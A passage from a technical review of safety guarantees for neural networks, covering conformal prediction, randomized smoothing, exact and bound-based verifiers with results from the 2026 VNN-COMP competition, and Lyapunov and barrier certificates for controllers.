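The method also works well with a Bayesian monitor. If the engineer divides each error by the monitor's standard deviation before sorting, the intervals widen when the standard deviation is large, and the multiplier comes from the calibration set instead of being fixed at 1.96. This would not have fixed the flight monitor. Its network changed during flight, so errors recorded before a failure are a poor guide to errors after it.

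### What the 95% is an average over

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive readings from one approach generally are not, for the same reason that consecutive camera images are not independent tests.

Conformal prediction gives each prediction its own interval, but even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over new cases. Suppose the sensor operates in clear air 90% of the time and in fog 10% of the time. If the intervals are always right in clear air but right only half the time in fog, they still have 95% coverage overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95).

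The engineer can calibrate separately for fog if there is enough data. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, since with fewer the position k is larger than n and the only valid interval is the whole range. A calibration set of 99 approaches would contain about ten in fog, which is too few. Splitting the cases more finely leaves even fewer in each group, and without further assumptions no method can guarantee 95% coverage at every exact input and still return usefully small sets.

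The 95% is also an average over calibration sets, and an engineer has only one, which may give lower coverage. With 99 points, about one calibration set in 40 gives intervals whose true coverage is below 90%. The engineer can reduce this risk by using more calibration data, or can choose a higher position than k and claim the coverage with a stated confidence.

### Distribution shift and whole trajectories

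If the car moves to a place where half of the approaches are in fog, the intervals above cover the true distance only 75% of the time. Several methods can handle such a shift, and each requires some other information in place of exchangeability.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed weighting the calibration scores in 2019. Each score's weight is the ratio of how common its input is now to how common it was during calibration, as in importance sampling. Fog has gone from 10% to 50%, so each score from fog gets a weight of 5 and each score from clear weather gets 0.56. This works if the engineer knows the new proportions and the sensor behaves in fog as it did before, so it does not correct for a degraded sensor.

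Another approach assumes only a limit on the size of the shift. If no event's probability has changed by more than d, coverage falls by at most d. In the fog example d is 0.4, so the guarantee drops to 55%, well below the actual 75%. To keep a 95% guarantee, the engineer would have to calibrate for a much smaller miss rate, but for a shift this large no finite interval is enough.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) dropped assumptions about the distribution altogether and used feedback. After each prediction, their method updates the miss rate it aims for:

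α_next = α_now + γ(0.05 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 0.0505. Over 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within one percentage point of 5%, whatever happens to the sensor. But the method needs the true distance after each prediction, and the misses can all occur just after the fog arrives, when they are most dangerous.

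A guarantee for a trajectory must cover all its readings at once. If each of 20 readings in an approach has a 95% interval and the misses are independent, all 20 intervals are right only 36% of the time. The engineer could divide the permitted miss rate by 20 and calibrate each reading at 99.75%, which needs at least 399 recorded approaches. It is usually better to give each approach a single score, its largest error over the 20 readings. The 95th smallest of 99 such scores gives a band that covers the entire approach with 95% probability. For the uniform error, this band is ±0.997 metres, less than 5 centimetres wider on each side than the ±0.95 metre interval for a single reading.

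The guarantee can also fail in a closed loop, because a controller that uses the intervals drives differently from the one that produced the calibration data. It may bring the vehicle to distances and speeds where the sensor makes different errors. The engineer then has to collect new calibration data with the final controller, or show that the errors do not depend on how the vehicle drives.

### Randomized smoothing

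Conformal prediction bounds how often the true answer falls outside the predicted set, while randomized smoothing addresses whether a small change to a particular input could change a classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that classifies many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common class.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above one half, no change to the input of total size less than

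R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 1.16. This is the binary form, which treats all other classes as a single rival. A more general version also uses the share of the runner-up and can give a larger radius.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible base classifier that still gives the winning class its share p of the noisy copies. This classifier has a flat boundary across the space of inputs, with the winning class on one side. For the share to be p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the input. Moving the input straight towards the boundary lowers the share, which reaches one half at the boundary. With any other base classifier that has the same p, the input must move at least as far before the share falls to one half.

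Suppose that the braking sensor's classifier answers "far" if the reading is above 10 metres, where the commanded speed stops increasing, and "near" otherwise. This is the worst-case design, so the certified radius equals the actual distance to the threshold. At a reading of 11.16 metres with σ = 0.5, 99% of the noisy copies get the answer "far", which gives a certified radius of 1.16 metres. This is larger than any error the sensor can make.

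For images, the radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly across them alters each by less than one step out of 255. The certificate therefore covers faint, carefully designed disturbances but very little fog or rain.

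Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound. The table shows the largest radius a tester can certify with 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5 if the network assigns every noisy copy to the same class.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
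| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in work adds less to the radius than the one before. A network that needs 5 milliseconds per image and handles one at a time would take more than eight minutes to process 100,000 copies. It could process only 100 in the half-second between the braking controller's readings. Certification therefore usually happens before deployment, on test images, and the result applies to those images rather than the ones the vehicle encounters later.

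More noise allows a larger radius but also hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the tight form of the radius in 2019, measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with at least a given radius. At a radius of 0.5 it was 49%, using a noise level at which 67% of unaltered images were classified correctly. At a radius of 1 it was 37%, and the extra noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 57%. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generation model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. More than a quarter of the images were still wrong or uncertified at that radius, which corresponds to an average disturbance of a third of one brightness step.

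Within its narrow scope, the certificate is stronger than a conformal interval. It applies to one input, wherever that input came from, and needs no representative data. The tester generates the noise, so the samples are independent by construction. But the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost can have a large certified radius around that input. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a manufacturer that certifies it but ships the original network has no certificate for its product.

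### Why smoothing has two labels

Randomized smoothing is both a formal and a probabilistic method under the 2018 definitions by Borg and colleagues. It is formal because it proves that the answer stays the same for every input within a radius, and probabilistic because the proof relies on a confidence bound from random samples. At 99.9% confidence, it may issue a wrong certificate for up to one input in a thousand on average. Deterministic robustness proofs bound a network's outputs without sampling, so they have no such error rate.

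Other reviews classify these methods differently. Tambon and colleagues separate robustness, uncertainty and verification, and smoothing relates to all three. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, count methods with statistical guarantees as formal if a proven bound extends their results from recorded data to unseen cases. By that standard, conformal prediction could also qualify.

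The wider definition is reasonable, because a theorem about probabilities is still a theorem. But it groups claims that hold without exception with claims that may fail once in a thousand times or once in twenty.

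## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal methods can also prove a universal claim without any sampling, but the computation may take longer than anyone can wait.

### Turning a property into a search

To prove that f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X, a verifier (a program that carries out such proofs) searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. Researchers call this result "sat", because the conditions for a counterexample are satisfiable. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the property is true and the result is called "unsat".

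For the braking controller with an exact sensor, the safety condition is f(x) ≤ 2x, so the verifier searches for a distance x between 0 and 50 metres with f(x) > 2x. None exists, because the commanded speed never exceeds x. With the faulty sensor, the verifier searches for a distance x and an error e with f(x + e) > 2x, and one solution is x = 0.2, e = 0.5. In this case the vehicle is 20 centimetres from the wall, the network commands 0.7 metres per second, and half a second later the vehicle is 15 centimetres past the wall. Random testing finds such a case about once in 80 steps, whereas the verifier solves for it directly.

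A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can pass a dangerous network, while incompleteness only means that the verifier sometimes gives no answer.

The methods differ in how they handle a slightly harder property, that the speed never exceeds 10 metres per second at any distance between 8 and 12 metres.

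∀x ∈ [8, 12]: f(x) ≤ 10

On this range x is positive, so the first neuron outputs x unchanged. Let z = x − 10 be the second neuron's input and a = ReLU(z) its output. Then f(x) = x − a, and z runs from −2 to 2.

### Exact solving

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for some branch of mathematics, here linear inequalities. Each ReLU adds one such choice, since either its input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is at least zero and passes through unchanged. Once the solver has fixed the choice for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly decide whether a counterexample exists.

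The example has two cases. If z ≤ 0, then a = 0 and the speed equals x, which is at most 10. If z ≥ 0, then a = x − 10 and the speed is exactly 10. The speed never exceeds 10 in either case, so the property holds.

Pulina and Tacchella applied SMT solvers to neural networks in 2010. Their networks used a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, so they replaced the curve with a simpler approximation and refined it whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not apply to the real network. The approach worked only for networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons. In 2016, Huang and colleagues used an SMT solver on image classifiers. They searched layer by layer through a finite set of changes to an image, so their guarantee covered the whole region around the image only if that set was fine enough.

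Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the largest advance with Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities that starts from trial values and repairs one violated condition at a time. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch like any other violation. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it repeatedly. Because many neurons never need to be split, Reluplex could handle networks with hundreds of neurons.

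### Why some networks are hard to verify

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that the right combination can be checked quickly once it is known, but finding it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of one such neuron per clause is therefore zero exactly when every clause holds. Fractional values could also make the sum zero, even when no choice of true and false values does. The proof excludes them by requiring ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) to be zero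 for each variable p, because between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends. Finding an input that makes all these terms zero solves the 3-SAT problem. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems of this kind, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Four verifiers solved all of them within the time limit. NP-completeness rules out a guarantee that a verifier will be fast on every network, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular network will take.

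### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear conditions, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that l and u are known bounds on the input of a neuron, with l below zero and u above it. A variable d, which must be 0 or 1, then encodes the ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·d,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

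If d = 1, the second and fourth conditions give a = z. If d = 0, the first and third give a = 0. The engineer uses a commercial solver such as Gurobi to find the largest value of x − a for x between 8 and 12, which is 10.

These solvers first let d take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but allows values of a that the neuron can't produce. They then branch, fixing d in one neuron after another until the answer is exact. How long this takes depends heavily on l and u. In a proof that the speed never falls below 8, the relaxed problem with the true bounds of −2 and 2 gives a minimum speed of exactly 8, so the solver can stop at once. With loose bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, the minimum is −491, so the solver has to branch, and in a network with thousands of neurons it may never finish.

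### Bounding the output

Good bounds are therefore useful to an exact solver, and sometimes they prove the property without one. The general theory of such bounds is abstract interpretation, which was developed decades before it was applied to neural networks. The verifier replaces the exact set of values that the network can produce with a simpler shape that contains it. If every point in the shape satisfies the property, so does the network. If some points violate it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce those values.

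Intervals are the simplest shape. For x between 8 and 12, the first neuron outputs at most 12 and the second at least 0, so the speed is at most 12. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same x. A speed of 12 would require the first neuron to receive a distance of 12 metres while the second received 10 or less.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in its input. For any α between 0 and 1,

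ReLU(z) ≥ αz

because the left side is at least as large whether z is positive or negative. Substituting this into the formula for the speed gives

f(x) = x − a ≤ x − α(x − 10) = (1 − α)x + 10α

which is largest at x = 12, where it equals 12 − 2α. With α = 0 the bound is 12, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is 10, which proves the property.

Zonotopes, another common shape, describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. The usual zonotope for this neuron corresponds to α = ½ and gives a bound of 11.

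| Method | Upper bound on the speed | Proves speed ≤ 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 12 | No |
| Zonotope | 11 | No |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Exact solving | 10 | Yes |

A large network has a separate α for each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. The verifier can adjust them all by gradient methods, much as training adjusts weights. Every setting between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only weaken the bound.

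### Branch-and-bound

The example is unusually easy because a single line per neuron is enough. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and often no choice of α closes them. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak.

One option is to split the input range. With plain intervals, a piece of width w between 10 and 12 metres gives a bound of 10 + w, so intervals alone never prove a limit of exactly 10. They can prove a limit of 10.1 with 20 pieces of width 0.1 between 10 and 12 metres and a single piece from 8 to 10. This takes little computation for one input, but cutting each of five inputs into 20 parts gives 3.2 million pieces, and an image would need far too many pieces to check.

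The other option is to split a neuron into its two cases, as an SMT solver does. If z ≥ 0, the speed is exactly 10. If z ≤ 0, the speed equals x, and a calculation that still uses the original range up to 12 would give a bound of 12. The verifier has to use the fact that x − 10 ≤ 0 in this branch. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x − 10) can only make the right-hand side larger, so

f(x) ≤ x − β(x − 10)

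and β = 1 gives 10. The two branches together prove the property.

These two kinds of adjustable number give α,β-CROWN its name. Ladner and colleagues describe the tool as combining branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors, which can bound many branches at once. The tool also derives extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of cases, and for smaller networks it passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. A 2025 addition discards the parts of a branch that the verifier has already shown to be safe. Its developers claim that this can cut the running time by more than half on stability problems for controllers, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

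Splitting helps a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds with adjustable α, but never splits. On a set of 186 aircraft problems, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Those problems come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, on which Katz and colleagues demonstrated Reluplex. Researchers had trained 45 networks to replace a very large look-up table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns left or right, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score.

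Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Such properties cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and a pilot could judge whether they make sense. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives the 186 problems. It allows 116 seconds per problem. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, and PyRAT, one of them, took less than 3 seconds on each of the first 45. Newer hardware accounts for part of this speed, but better bounds and splitting probably account for more, since there are far too many possible cases for any hardware to check individually.

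There were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so some of the networks violate some of the properties. Neither a counterexample nor a proof about one piece of advice shows whether two aircraft would collide, because the system gives new advice as they move. Proving that they would miss each other requires computing reachable sets of the closed loop.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a missing answer scores zero.

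The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which are groups of related instances. The main ranking used the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
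| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 (61%) | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 (53%) | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 (50%) | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 (46%) | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 (41%) | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 (17%) | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 (8%) | 254 | 0 | 955 |

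Developers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It came within 56 instances of the winner, which builds on years of published research.

The overall share of 94% makes the field look slightly better than it is. Almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest. Its results on individual benchmarks vary much more.

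| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
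| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Challenging certified training | Not listed | New in 2026 | 38 of 60 |

In 2025 the competition had only seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in its main track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. Its share was lower in 2026 because the participants voted eight more benchmarks into the main track, which made the material harder. On the 16 benchmarks that were in the main track both years, some of them revised, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. Its clearest gain was on CIFAR-100. Small changes on other benchmarks may only reflect which images were in the test set.

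### Scale

Critics of formal verification argue that it works only on networks much smaller than the ones people use. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, and the 2026 competition included only 18 questions about it. Leading language models are far larger, and proving properties of them raises additional problems.

However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the much larger VGG-16 but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The comparison is uneven because the transformer benchmark leaves out images that a simple method can verify. Transformers also contain operations that straight lines approximate badly.

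For ReLU networks, a better guide to difficulty is the number of neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the set under study. In the braking example, that was one of the two neurons. One of the benchmarks, Relusplitter, shows this with networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function using more such neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. A wider range of network inputs has a similar effect because the inputs to more neurons can then change sign. A proof for tiny changes to a photograph may therefore take seconds, while one for larger changes never finishes.

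Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify by including the bounds in the training objective, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard-width network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every colour value classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66%. When the goal was 8 steps, those figures fell to 57% and 35%. A wider network trained for the 2-step goal was slightly more accurate, at 85%, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60% and ran out of time on another 14%, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

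The objection is therefore largely right about cameras and other high-dimensional inputs, where proofs cover only tiny changes to the input or are unavailable. It is much weaker for small controllers with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, for which verifiers can now give complete answers in seconds.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same network and input if they add numbers in a different order. In 2021, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct misclassified images inside regions that an exact verifier had certified as safe.

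Ordinary bugs matter too, because a verifier is a complicated program. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a case where the verifier Marabou encoded a transformer for the solver Gurobi, which could then report that no counterexample existed on problems that should have had one. A rival team found the fault.

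Wrong answers are difficult to count because the organisers usually don't know the correct answers. They catch a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2025 they noticed that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results. The main track had 62 wrong answers with strict checking, and 495 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the condition by up to a millionth.

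The 2025 results for individual benchmarks show conflicts that the strict count missed. On the 1,080 sentence problems, SobolBox reported 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples, so their answers must conflict on at least 362 problems. The strict count penalised SobolBox for only 21 answers. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer says its proofs are unsound. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 answers conflict. NNV had exactly 19 wrong answers in the tolerant count and none in the strict one. For larger networks, NNV's developers had added a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. That method may well explain the conflict, in which case statistical claims were scored as proofs.

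The rules changed again in 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output then misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't count against another tool's proof. This is reasonable for scoring, but it means the number of wrong answers in the table is a lower limit.

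Those 1,135 wrong answers also differ in kind. Agate gave 955 of them, and its developer reports that a late bug produced invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time but don't approve an unsafe network. The published totals don't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs. NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers are harder to dismiss, because it finished fourth overall and had made only five errors under strict checking the year before.

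A clean record can also mean that nobody was able to catch the errors. On the vision transformers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result could be a breakthrough or a bug, and the competition can't tell which. (Elsewhere ACT made ten errors and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems, so a bug seems more likely.)

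Two good replies each answer part of this objection. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors weaken the result without making it false. PyRAT's developers say it does this on ordinary processors, but they don't claim the same for the graphics processors it uses for larger networks. An engineer can also prove a stricter property than necessary, such as a speed limit of 10 when 10.1 would be safe, which leaves a margin for small differences between machines.

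Testing verifiers on problems with known answers helps reveal their bugs. The 3-SAT benchmark provides such problems, as does SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. On SoundnessBench in 2026, α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error and NeuralSAT made eight.

The most convincing remedy is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof for the braking controller consists of the number α = 1 and the fact that x − (x − 10) = 10, which a reader can confirm without trusting any verifier. A large network's proof would contain every branch and its multipliers and could be very long, but checking it requires only simple arithmetic. Researchers have built verifiers that produce such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so for now most users have to trust the tool.

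### What the properties cover

The most serious objection is that a correct proof may establish the wrong property. About two thirds of the instances in the 2026 main track concern local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a small region around one image or sentence. Researchers use this narrow specification when they can't define what a pedestrian or a stop sign is.

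The regions can be extremely small. One benchmark concerns slight movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but a real robot's camera would move outside such a range almost immediately.

Local robustness checks still have some value, mainly when they find counterexamples. On the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved any property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45. Two of the benchmark's three networks classify over 95% of German test signs correctly, so ordinary accuracy gave little indication of the problem. But removing all such counterexamples would show only that a network's answers are stable near the test images.

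Better specifications are available where the inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu. Another benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, uses networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to lie in a certain range when the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. A benchmark on electricity grids tests whether the settings a network proposes respect the limits of power lines and generators, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 instances. Since 2026 the competition's format has also supported properties that compare two runs of a network or two different networks, such as a requirement that one input never produce a higher output than another.

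For cameras, some researchers add a second network that generates the images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. In 2026 the best tools proved 8 of these properties, refuted 12 and left one open. For the braking controller, such a proof could establish that the sensor error never exceeds 1 metre, which the earlier calculations assumed.

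The method replaces a specification of all road scenes, which is impossible to write, with one that a verifier can handle. Its weakness is that the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes fog if the generator never learned to generate foggy scenes. Showing that the generated images resemble those from a real camera is again a statistical problem.

Two of the competition's benchmarks check more than single outputs by including a model of how the system moves. One checks networks that certify a safe set for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the property must hold over the entire bounded state space. The other tests whether a controller brings a small drone back to a stable position. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 drone problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The network being verified has only 275 parameters, but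 a proof about it is more informative about safety than one about a few pixels in a network 500,000 times larger.

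## Stability and safety certificates from control theory

A proof about a network covers its outputs, but whether a vehicle crashes also depends on how it responds to them. Suppose that each command of the braking controller takes half a second to reach the brakes. The vehicle then always moves at the speed that the network chose for the previous distance, p:

x_next = x − 0.5·f(p)

A vehicle that passes the 20-metre mark at full speed then reaches 15, 10, 5 and 0 metres, and it hits the wall at 5 metres per second. The network has not changed, and f(x) ≤ 2x still holds for every distance, so a verifier that examines only the network can't detect the problem.

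Control theory analyzes the whole loop using certificates. A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies a condition at every step (or every instant), and this condition implies a conclusion about the system's entire future.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A system is stable around a target state if it stays near the target whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if it also approaches the target. A Lyapunov function V can prove either kind of stability. It is similar to energy, and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V never rises as the system moves, the system is stable, and if V always falls until the system reaches the target, the system is asymptotically stable.

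A barrier function h is at least zero on a set of safe states and negative on every unsafe state. The barrier condition limits how fast h can decrease as the system's state changes.

| Certificate | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function V | V(x_next) < V(x) | dV/dt < 0 |
| Barrier function h | h(x_next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(x), with 0 < λ ≤ 1 | dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), with α > 0 |

If the state follows dx/dt = F(x), the chain rule gives dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x) and dh/dt = ∇h(x)·F(x). The engineer can therefore check the conditions without solving the equations of motion.

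For the braking controller with an exact sensor and no delay, V = x² works as a certificate. Up to 10 metres, the distance halves at each step, so V falls to a quarter of its value. Beyond 10 metres, the vehicle moves 5 metres closer at each step, so V also falls. Starting from 20 metres, V takes the values 400, 225, 100, 25 and so on.

This doesn't yet show that the vehicle is safe. If the network read the distance only every 1.5 seconds, a vehicle 4 metres from the wall would travel 6 metres and end up 2 metres beyond it, even though V would fall from 16 to 4. The barrier function h = x shows that this can't happen with readings every half-second. In that case, x_next is exactly 0.5·x when x is at most 10 metres and greater than 0.5·x when x is larger, so the condition holds with λ = 0.5 for every x ≥ 0. The vehicle covers at most half of the remaining distance in each step, so it never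 crosses the wall. If the network adjusted the speed continuously, dx/dt = −f(x) ≥ −x would satisfy the continuous condition with α = 1.

The faulty sensor breaks the certificate. At x = 0.5 with e = 1, the network reads 1.5 metres and the vehicle travels 0.75 metres, so the next distance is −0.25, but the condition requires at least 0.25. Subtracting a metre from every reading repairs the certificate, because the commanded speed can then never exceed f(x). However, V = x² no longer always falls, since a vehicle 2 metres away whose sensor reads a metre short will stop there. The repaired controller is safe, but it is only guaranteed to bring the vehicle to within about 2 metres of the wall.

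Finding a barrier function is harder when it must also exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable. For a car with speed v whose brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, a suitable choice is

h = x − v²/(2b)

The second term is the braking distance. With b = 8, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop, so at 2 metres from the wall h is about −54. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore keeps the car safe from any state with h ≥ 0. Engineers can also enforce such a condition while the car is driving.

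### Proofs for flight controllers that learn

NASA's neural flight controllers raised a harder problem, because their networks kept changing in the air. The usual Lyapunov proof for such a controller includes the learning in the state. In a version with a single weight, let y be the tracking error, which is the gap between the aircraft's actual and intended response. Let w be the difference between the network's weight and the correct one, and φ the signal that the weight multiplies. Then

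dy/dt = −c·y + w·φ

dw/dt = −γ·φ·y

The first equation states that the tracking error would die away at rate c if the weight were right. The second is the learning rule, and γ, the adaptive gain, sets its speed. Taking V = y² + w²/γ, the terms containing w cancel and leave

dV/dt = −2c·y²

V never rises, so neither error can grow without limit. The designer does not need to know the correct weight, because the learning rule is chosen to make the terms cancel.

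The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the right correction. If even the best setting leaves a remainder of up to D, then V is certain to fall only while |y| is larger than D/c. Inside that band V can rise and the weights can drift, so designers add terms to the learning rule to limit the drift. Many of the results for neural controllers in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) are of this weaker kind. They show that, under assumptions such as smooth dynamics, all signals stay bounded and the tracking error ends up in a small region around zero. For an aircraft, someone still has to work out whether it can fly safely with errors of that size.

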